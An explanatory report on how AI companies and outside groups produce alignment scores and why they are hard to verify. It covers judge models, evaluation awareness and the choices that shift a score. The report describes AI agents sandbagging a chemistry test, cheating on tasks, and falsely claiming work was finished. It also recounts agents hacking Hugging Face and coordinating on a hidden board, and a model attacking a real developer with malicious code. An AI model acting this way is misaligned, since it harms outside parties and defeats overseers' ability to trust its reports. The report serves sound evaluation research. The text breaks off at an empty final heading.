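# Self-reported alignment metrics and the limits of third-party verification

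## What is an alignment score, and what would it take to check one?

Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what its developers or users want. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington policy institute CSIS, defines a system as misaligned when its behavior diverges from what its developers or users intended. AI companies now publish alignment scores, or alignment metrics, which are numbers meant to show how often or how badly a model diverges in this way. The companies produce most of these numbers themselves, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

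The definition is broad enough to include simple mistakes about context, such as a chatbot advising someone to walk to the car wash because traffic is bad (an example from CSIS). The published scores mostly concern more purposeful behavior, much of it by agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can deceive its user, such as by reporting that a program passed tests the agent never ran. It can also cheat on the task. *Progress Report* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, describes runs on METR's own long tasks that looked successful although the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way. An agent can also exceed its permissions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a group of OpenAI's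 agents spent several days in 2026 hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorized message board.

METR rates such incidents on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, and deceptiveness measures what it did to avoid detection or hide the evidence. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which the big developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from test environments or made up results. In the progress report, METR judged overall that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or to look as if they had. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

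A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break out of a sealed test environment, while a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do, such as whether it tries to break out. Alignment scores come from propensity evaluations, which are harder to interpret. One success establishes a capability, but a tendency depends on the instructions, the tools, the difficulty of the task and many other factors, so a rate of misbehavior is meaningful only for the set of situations that produced it.

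The two also get mixed up in practice. CSIS describes a chemistry test, from research by OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, in which a model found a note saying that the company would not deploy it if it performed too well. The model reasoned that it should get some answers wrong, so its score would have understated its ability in chemistry.

In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), METR co-founder Beth Barnes explained that companies' safety arguments then relied on capability evaluations, and that alignment evaluations might come later. This was reasonable, because a safety argument doesn't need to show how a model would behave if the model can't do serious harm. But METR now finds that agents complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. As models become more capable, safety arguments have to rely more on evidence about how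 the models tend to behave.

### Two percent of a thousand tasks

Take an invented case. A company releases a model and reports that it misbehaved in 2% of 1,000 simulated tasks. Someone at the company wrote 1,000 scenarios, each with a job to do and some opening to do it improperly. In one of them the job is to fix a bug in an imaginary firm's software, and an administrator's password sits in a file that the instructions put off limits. The model works through each scenario on a sealed-off computer while a program records every step. A judge model, meaning a second AI model with written instructions for grading, then reads each transcript and marks it as acceptable or as misbehavior. It marks 20 of them, and 20 out of 1,000 is 2%. (In an automated behavioral audit, yet another AI model plays out the scenario with the model under test.)

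The transcripts may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. The chain of thought is often the best clue to whether a false statement was a mistake or a lie, but outside users often cannot see it. CSIS also points to work by Anthropic and OpenAI suggesting that future models may learn to leave things out of it.

The 2% would most likely appear in the model's system card, the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. It might also appear in a risk report, a company's written argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose, but it would play a smaller part there than one might expect. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is very unlikely. Four sub-claims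 support this claim. The first three are based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, and the way the company trained the current models, respectively. Only the fourth is based on the alignment assessment, which is where a figure like the 2% would belong.

Companies publish alignment scores partly because customers who hand an agent their code or email want some assurance about it. OpenAI says it invites outside experts to test its models partly to foster trust. Companies' own commitments are another reason. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a pledge that companies made in a White House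 accord to work with external auditors or evaluators. California and dozens of countries also want to make AI audits mandatory, according to LAist's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### What a reader takes on trust

Anyone can calculate part of the uncertainty in the 2%. If the 1,000 tasks are a fair sample from a larger pool, the rate for the whole pool probably lies between about 1.2% and 3.1% (a 95% confidence interval). That error is modest, and testing on more tasks would reduce it. The bigger doubts concern details for which the reader has only the company's word: who wrote the tasks, which version of the model was tested, who ran the test, who graded it, and who chose to publish the result.

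The percentage depends on which tasks are counted. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 tasks gave the model no real opportunity to misbehave. All 20 failures then fall among the other 500, and the rate that a worried customer should care about is 4%. A company that writes its own tasks can also train its model on something close to them, perhaps without meaning to. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, raises this worry about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, saying it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

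An alignment score also depends on which version of the model was tested. Training produces a series of checkpoints, copies of the model saved along the way, which can behave differently. Companies also use models internally long before releasing them to the public. Apollo Research reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face hack because the problem arose much earlier in development. So a score of 2% for the released model may be accurate but provide little evidence about the copy that employees were using three months earlier.

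Whoever runs the test sets its conditions, including which tools the model has, how long it may work and whether crashed runs count. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is especially hard to control and may change how the model behaves. The nonprofit lab Transluce varied the identity of the person a model believed it was talking to while keeping the tasks the same. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously with employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. If something similar happens in the invented test, the 2% is the rate for a model that is behaving better than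 it otherwise would, and the transcripts may not show this.

Grading errors can make the published rate too high or too low. If the judge model catches 80% of real misbehavior and wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs, about 10 of the 20 flags would be real failures and 10 would be mistakes. The judge would have missed about 3 more failures, for a total of 13, so the published 2% would be too high. If the judge never flags an innocent run but catches only a quarter of the bad ones, the same 20 flags would mean 80 failures, a true rate of 8%. Only someone with the transcripts could tell which case applies.

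Last, someone decided to publish this number. If the company ran ten tests and reported only the four with the best results, every figure in its system card could be correct and the overall picture could still be badly skewed. This is selective disclosure, and even a thorough check of the published 2% would not reveal it.

### Four kinds of checking

"Verification" gets used loosely for at least four jobs, and they bear on different parts of that list.

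The simplest check is to rerun the same test. An outsider would need the 1,000 tasks, the same checkpoint, the settings, and the judge model with its grading instructions. A rerun catches mistakes and invented results. The score won't match exactly because models vary from run to run, and getting 27 failures instead of 20 would be well within chance. A rerun also repeats every flaw in the tasks and grading, such as scenarios that don't tempt the model to misbehave.

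An outsider can get around that by writing new tasks, grading them independently and seeing whether the model still looks good. The results are evidence about the model, but only indirectly about the 2%. A rate of 9% on harder scenarios would not contradict the company's figure, because the two percentages measure different things. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, evaluated Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. A second test can confirm that a score went down without showing why, which is a serious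 limit if the score is supposed to predict what the model does when nobody is testing it.

A checker can also review the company's evidence without testing the model, asking whether the company's tests and arguments support its conclusion. METR (2026) did this for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development, which argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR some non-public material as well as the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a much thinner review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. For the invented score, a reviewer might ask to see the judge's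 error rates or a list of the tests that the company left out. But a reviewer who works from documents still relies on the company to describe its tests correctly.

The fourth job is an audit, in which an outsider checks whether the company complied with a standard and reports the result. A standard might require a company to test every checkpoint it uses internally, on tasks kept out of training, and to publish all the results. An auditor with the power to inspect records could then check all five matters, including the choice of what to publish. OpenAI divides the work outsiders do for it into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject experts. Independent evaluations and expert probing amount to different tests, and a methodology review is a review of evidence, so the list includes neither rerunning nor auditing.

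The lack of auditing is understandable, because there is not yet much to audit against. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still only discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. UK AISI judged, in early lessons from its own testing, that the science was too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute.

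One response is to get the companies to make such claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, and borrows from auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model subverting its own developers: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no propensity for it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that the company would detect reasoning aimed at subversion. A low score on a propensity evaluation bears directly on the second claim. Checking the others requires training records, logs of internal use and trials of the company's monitoring, which even a flawless rerun of the 1,000 tasks would not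 provide.

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, Barnes (2024) wrote that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight. People have taken METR for the AI companies' auditor because its name appears so often beside their results. METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to deploy. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released.

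That statement dates from May 2024, and METR's position has improved a good deal since. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Such access could let METR establish who ran a test, on which checkpoint, and which other tests the company ran but left out. It would not supply the missing standard, so for now METR can still offer only a well-informed judgment of the company's evidence.

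## Who designs, runs and publishes the scores?

AI companies mostly design, run and publish the scores themselves. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. A few outside organizations now publish scores for many companies' models. Most of these organizations are also businesses, and some sell services to the companies they score.

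### Anthropic's automated behavioral audit

Anthropic calls its automated behavioral audit the most comprehensive alignment test it runs. The fullest public description is in the Fable 5.1 card, from September 2026. Anthropic ran the audit on Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users.

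The audit starts from a list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. In some, a user asks for help with something harmful. Others give the model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, and others are routine work or odd situations that might bring out surprising behavior.

A second AI model, the investigator, acts out a scenario description with the model under test. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model), plays the user, and invents tools and their results. It can write earlier turns in the tested model's voice to see whether the model continues the same behavior. It can also rewind and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. Some sessions give the tested model real tools on a sealed-off computer. These sessions can include copies of Anthropic's internal code or begin from real sessions inside the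 company. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used two investigators, the older Mythos 5 and a "helpful-only" variant of it without the usual safeguards. Each investigator ran the conversation scenarios once, and these runs contributed to a total of about 4,100 sessions per tested model.

The judge, also Mythos 5, then scores each session on several dozen dimensions, each with a maximum of 10. These include deceiving users, falsely claiming that a task is complete, skipping a required human approval, and character traits such as warmth. The judge scores nearly every session on nearly every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. Anthropic averages each dimension's scores across all sessions. Because the averages depend so much on the mix of scenarios, Anthropic considers them valuable "primarily for comparing models".

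The nearest thing to an overall score is a dimension called "misaligned behavior", which covers both helping people do harm and undesirable actions the model takes by itself. The score combines how often a model misbehaves with how badly, so it isn't a percentage. An average of 1.7 could come from a model that scored 8 in one session in ten and 1 in the rest, or from a model that scored 2 in seven sessions in ten and 1 in the rest. Most people would worry much more about the first model.

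Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on this measure than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to believe users who claimed, without proof, to have permission for something harmful. But it falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than previous models did. So Anthropic does publish results that make a new model look worse than an old one.

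Anthropic also lists the audit's limitations. Flaws in the simulated computers can show the model that it is being tested. Most sessions are in English, few are very long, and the investigator has to play any other AI agents in the scenario. The company wants to test more impossible tasks, because models given one sometimes look for weaknesses in their sandbox, the sealed-off environment they work in.

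Before publication, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The review found the draft accurate, and the figures Mythos 5 spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations were that the draft described one incident from external testing but covered two related observations only in aggregate, and that it left out some gaps in the audit that staff had identified. Anthropic broadly agreed, and replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe the two observations and that some behaviors are too rare to measure in any feasible number of sessions. Most companies tell readers less about what they left out. But the reviewer was a Claude model, like the investigators and the judge, and Anthropic wrote its instructions.

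### What the audit says about each new Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026) called the model "our most aligned model to date" on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Two months later, Claude Opus 5.5 took the top place, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claimed the best scores "of any model to date". *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) describes a comparison with recent Claude models across roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic's claim sounds as if it covers the whole industry, though the same page elsewhere refers to the strongest model the company has tested.

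Anthropic also broadened its alignment audit for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. This was an improvement, since the Fable 5.1 card had listed long and impossible tasks as weak spots three weeks earlier. The test had grown before, too. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary, gives 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios for an earlier version. Each time the scenarios change, Anthropic has to rerun the older models to get a fair comparison. A trend line drawn from the scores in successive system cards compares results from different tests.

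A model can also do well on the audit and badly on a related test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 includes separate tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared. It also had the highest rate of helping with legitimate and dual-use security work, so both results may reflect a general willingness to help. A customer worried about misuse might care more about the refusal rate than about the audit.

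The launch page names METR among the external evaluators that tested Opus 5.5. But METR (2026) studied the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. One alignment figure in their system card that drew criticism concerns evaluation awareness. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

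In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being evaluated changed its behavior, in either direction. The criticism is fair, because without such an estimate nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much to discount the audit scores.

### Petri, the public version

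In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates the same kind of test. Anyone can run it on any model they can access. The first release included 111 sample scenario instructions.

Outsiders can use Petri to run a test similar to the audit behind Anthropic's scores and see whether the models come out in a similar order. They cannot rerun the audit itself with Petri alone, because they would also need Anthropic's scenario collection, the helpful-only investigator, and the internal code and staff sessions that some scenarios use.

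Anthropic used to make some comparisons with rivals this way. Its Claude Opus 4.5 card has a section called "External comparisons with Petri", and its Mythos Preview card has a similar one. The contents lists of the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cards have no such section. Including rivals also raises a fairness problem. One of the audit's dimensions measures violations of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and OpenAI never promised that its models would follow that document.

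### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI has relied more on real conversations. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that, on conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, the model's reasoning mode was deceptive in 2.1% of responses, down from 4.8% for the earlier model o3. That December, OpenAI researchers described a method they called production evaluations, which produces such figures before a release. They take past conversations with identifying details removed, cut off the old model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checks the new replies for particular kinds of misbehavior.

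In this method real users supply the scenarios, so no investigator model is needed and the model under test sees fewer signs that it is being tested. The resulting rate is also a rough forecast of how often users will run into the problem. But ordinary conversations rarely create opportunities for serious misbehavior, so the method is weak at detecting it. The method is also hard for outsiders to repeat, because OpenAI holds the conversations.

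OpenAI also uses invented situations. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), it reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Like Anthropic, OpenAI publishes some unflattering comparisons with its own earlier models, but it has sometimes published less detail. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones.

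Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. How informative the sabotage result is depends on how strongly the tests tempted the model, and an outsider would need to see the scenarios to judge that.

xAI has used a test that other people wrote. Its model card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, gives results on MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. MASK first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else and counts how often it lies. Grok 4.1 lied in 49% of cases in its reasoning mode. xAI's own risk framework set the limit at 50%, so the model passed. xAI did not write the questions, but it ran the test and chose the passing mark.

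Anthropic also ran MASK on Mythos 5.1. A public test like this makes it easier to compare companies, but only if they use the same settings and grader.

### The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Each company ran its internal tests with some of the other's usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in simulated scenarios much like those in its audit. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), invented facts, schemed, or put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's.

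Neither company's results consistently favored its own models. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as its own models or better overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse. It saw some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in every model except o3. OpenAI found that the Claude models respected the priority order of instructions well but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models but were also less useful.

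The exchange showed that competitors can give each other enough access for a meaningful test, but it was a pilot, and neither company presented it as an exact comparison. Each had developed its tests on its own models, which it knew far better than the other's. The results were already partly out of date when they came out, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 by then. A year later, the contents lists of Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have no entry for a second exchange.

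### Scores from outside the labs

In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Petrova and Burden ranked 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios. Both work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies and sells their work to AI developers, among others. Prolific has no obvious reason to favor one developer, but it benefits if developers decide they need more human evaluation.

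The scenarios cover 37 behaviors in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. Petrova and Burden wrote some by hand, based on real incidents. They generated others with Petri and with Bloom, another open-source tool for creating behavioral tests, and had people review those. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan mentions having been through a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism. Many scenarios apply more pressure only if the model starts to give way.

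Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass rate at 90.0%, followed by Opus 4.5, the grader, at 89.9%. The rate was 87.1% for GPT-5.2, 70.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 66.7% for Grok 4.1. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest rate at 42.8%.

The judge was a Claude model and gave the top scores to two Claude models, which raises the suspicion of bias. Petrova and Burden cite earlier work in which judge models gave higher scores to models from their own family, but they report negligible bias of this kind in their own data. They also had people regrade 50 of the scenarios, and the human and AI scores were strongly correlated (0.84). But the judge chose the same category as the humans (pass, borderline or fail) only 70% of the time. The two also agreed very little about which faults an answer contained, so the judge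 may often have reached the same verdict as the humans for different reasons.

The gap between the top and the bottom of this table is too large for such problems to explain, but the models ranked 6th to 18th are only 0.55 points apart on the five-point scale. Their order also depends on whether they are ranked by pass rate or average score. Petrova and Burden use pass rate, which puts Grok 4.1 eighth, but average score would put it eleventh.

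Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rates for Google's two models are nearly as far apart as those of any pair on the list, so a developer's name is a poor guide to a particular model's behavior.

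With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. If each scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 could therefore come from a single scenario. A single scenario can't explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8%, which requires cheating in at least 16 of the 25.

Gray Swan sells security testing and protection for AI systems, so it benefits when the public worries about misbehaving agents. It has also worked with large AI developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These interests are a reason to want the transcripts open to inspection, especially with an OpenAI model in first place, though they aren't evidence that the tracker favors OpenAI.

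| Score | Designed by | Run by | Graded by | Published by | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral audit, Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Claude models |
| Deception rate, GPT-5 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Automated monitor | OpenAI | OpenAI models |
| MASK, Grok 4.1 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | xAI | Automated grader | xAI | xAI models |
| 2025 exchange | Each company | Each company | Mostly AI models | Each company | Both companies' models |
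| 904-scenario leaderboard | Petrova and Burden | Prolific | Claude Opus 4.5 | Prolific | 24 models, nine developers |
| Cheating tracker | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Several developers' models |

### Why the percentages do not line up

It is tempting to put all these percentages in one list and sort it. The Fable 5.1 card shows why that fails, because Anthropic reports very different rates for what is underneath a single model:

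- In everyday use inside Anthropic, the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.
- In a large group of coding exercises during training, it cheated and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes.
- In the training exercises it shared with other recent models, it attempted to cheat in roughly 20% of episodes.
- In computer tasks that began at a login screen, with no password supplied, it tried to guess or find credentials every time.

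All four figures describe a model going beyond what it was supposed to do, but they differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Much of the difference comes from opportunity, because few everyday requests involve a restriction worth evading, while every case in the login test does. The figures also use different units, and a long training episode offers many more chances to misbehave than a single response. Counting all attempts to cheat also gives a far higher figure than counting only the successful ones.

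A fair ranking tests every model with the same scenarios, tools and time limits, and grades them the same way. Anthropic's audit meets that standard for the Claude models it tests together. The Prolific and Gray Swan rankings come closer to meeting it across companies, each for the behaviors it covers.

Even two outside scores can't be compared directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 10% of Prolific's scenarios, and Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. These figures don't show that Claude's misbehavior fell by more than half in a year, because Prolific counts borderline answers as failures and many of its scenarios are conversations with no opportunity to cheat.

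## How much can the maker of a test change its result?

The maker of a test can make a model's score several times higher, or reverse the order of two models, without changing either model or reporting anything false. Most of this influence comes from ordinary design decisions, such as how many scenarios of each kind to include. Evaluation awareness can distort the score further, even if everyone makes those decisions in good faith.

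### Weighting deception against overreach

Suppose a company tests two models. Model A fails 2% of the deception scenarios and 12% of the overreach scenarios, while model B fails 6% and 4%. If deception counts for 80% of the overall score, A's weighted failure rate is 4.0% (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12) and B's is 5.6%, so A looks better aligned. With equal weights, the rates are 7% for A and 5% for B, so B looks better aligned.

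| Weight on deception | Weight on overreach | Model A | Model B | Lower failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4.0% | 5.6% | A |
| 67% | 33% | 5.3% | 5.3% | Tie |
| 50% | 50% | 7.0% | 5.0% | B |

No single set of weights is correct. A bank that relies on an agent's reports might care mostly about deception, while a firm that gives agents access to its servers might care more about overreach.

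The weights matter even if nobody chooses them openly. If a test averages its score over 800 deception scenarios and 200 overreach scenarios, deception gets 80% of the weight and overreach gets 20%. If the company then adds 600 overreach scenarios, perhaps because of a recent incident, the weights become equal and B overtakes A. The new scenarios may well improve the test.

Anthropic uses its audit averages mainly to compare models, but as in the example, the comparison can also depend on the mix of scenarios. A model keeps its lead under any weights only if it does better on every kind of scenario. Publishing a separate rate for each kind solves most of this problem, since readers can then apply their own weights.

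An average can also hide where the failures are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer peralice describes running an unfinished cheating benchmark on Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated about 0% of the time in almost every environment, but it cheated enough in two to bring the average to about 10%. Reporting the median environment instead of the average would make the model look nearly perfect, while reporting the worst one would make it look much less trustworthy.

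### What counts as a failure

Someone also has to decide where acceptable behavior ends, and a large simulated test by UK AISI shows how much can depend on that decision. AISI built the test after Mythos 5 attacked a real developer in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model works on a hacking exercise with a clearly defined target. The model starts with a summary of its earlier failed attempts and can attack outsiders whose software the target might use.

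Misbehavior in this test typically progresses through five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and 0% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

If the first stage, investigating an outsider, counted as a failure, every model would do badly, because all eight did it frequently. Counting the development and testing of an attack as a failure would also separate GPT-5.5 from Opus 5.5, which are tied at 0%. GPT-5.5 sometimes reached that stage without delivering the attack, while Opus 5.5 never reached it. AISI published how often each model reached each stage, so readers can choose which stage to count as a failure.

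The result also depends on whether a test asks a model questions or observes what it does. In another experiment, AISI resumed the original incident in simulation and edited the notes that Mythos 5 was working from, adding more and more evidence that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the edits increased, Mythos 5 more often said correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. A test made up of questions would have given Mythos 5 a good score for its judgment in a situation where it almost always behaved badly.

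Even a simple count of incidents depends on which incidents and which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. XenoSpectrum reports that in ten of the Mythos 5 runs from the same evaluation, faulty instructions had put the intended route to the solution off limits, and that the model tried to attack along that route anyway in seven of the ten, or 70%. A defender of the model could accurately quote the lower figure, and a critic could accurately quote the higher one.

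### Trying harder, and testing more checkpoints

A tester who tries harder to provoke misbehavior will usually find more of it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of attempts at a scenario, and the attempts are independent. If the tester makes 30 attempts, the chance of at least one failure is about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). The model's score could be 2% or 45%, depending on whether the tester counts failed attempts or scenarios with at least one failure. This matters for real scores because the investigator model in Anthropic's audit can rewind and try again.

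Effort also includes how strongly the instructions push the model. Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Google's Gemini models coding tasks in the company's own alignment research code. The tasks were honeypots, meaning they contained a deliberate opportunity to misbehave. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompts encouraged them to act more like independent agents or gave them a hidden goal. The unprompted result is a better guide to ordinary use, while the prompted one gives some idea of how far the good behavior extends. If a company published only one of these results, its choice would greatly change readers' impression of the models.

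Practical limits can also lower a score. Opus 4.8 often ran out of context (the text a model can work with at one time) during AISI's test, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its 8% might have been higher in longer runs. When GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the reason was usually a practical obstacle, so it might score above 0% in a test where the attack was easier.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score can produce an apparent improvement through luck alone. If ten checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 2% and each is tested on 1,000 tasks, their measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest will typically be around 1.4%. A company that released that checkpoint and published its score would be reporting a 30% improvement that didn't exist.

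Ordinary development is probably a bigger worry than deliberate cherry-picking of this kind. A company that finds a problem will normally try to fix it and test again until the results are good enough. This is a sensible way to develop a model, but the released version is then one that passed these particular tests, so its score will tend to overstate how well it behaves in situations that nobody tested. The remedy is to keep some scenarios out of the process entirely and run them once at the end.

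### Can a Claude model judge Claude?

A judge model's ordinary mistakes can make a score too high or too low, but favoritism is more worrying because it could consistently benefit one company. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tested whether its models rated a transcript more favorably when told that Claude had written it. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism and Sonnet 4.6 showed less. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the bias was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale.

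If a Claude judge scores every Claude model slightly too favorably, the bias should mostly cancel out when Claude models are compared with each other. The bias matters more when the judge compares Claude with another company's model, because average audit scores often differ by only a few tenths of a point. In the same summary, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 average roughly 2.3 to 2.5 for misaligned behavior, so a bias of 0.2 could change the order of two models that close together.

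Anthropic's test also covers only favoritism that comes from telling the judge who wrote the transcript. A judge might recognize its own family's style without a label. It might also share a blind spot with the model it is grading, for example if similar training had led both to accept the same shortcut. Removing the labels would not correct a shared blind spot. A better check is to have a judge from another company grade the same transcripts and have people regrade a sample, as Petrova and Burden did with 50 of their scenarios.

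Human graders make mistakes too. When peralice reviewed the runs that automated graders had flagged as cheating by Fable 5.2, the model's explanations were so convincing that the graders seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. A hurried reviewer could easily have cleared those runs, making the published cheating rate lower and less accurate.

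### When the model recognizes the test

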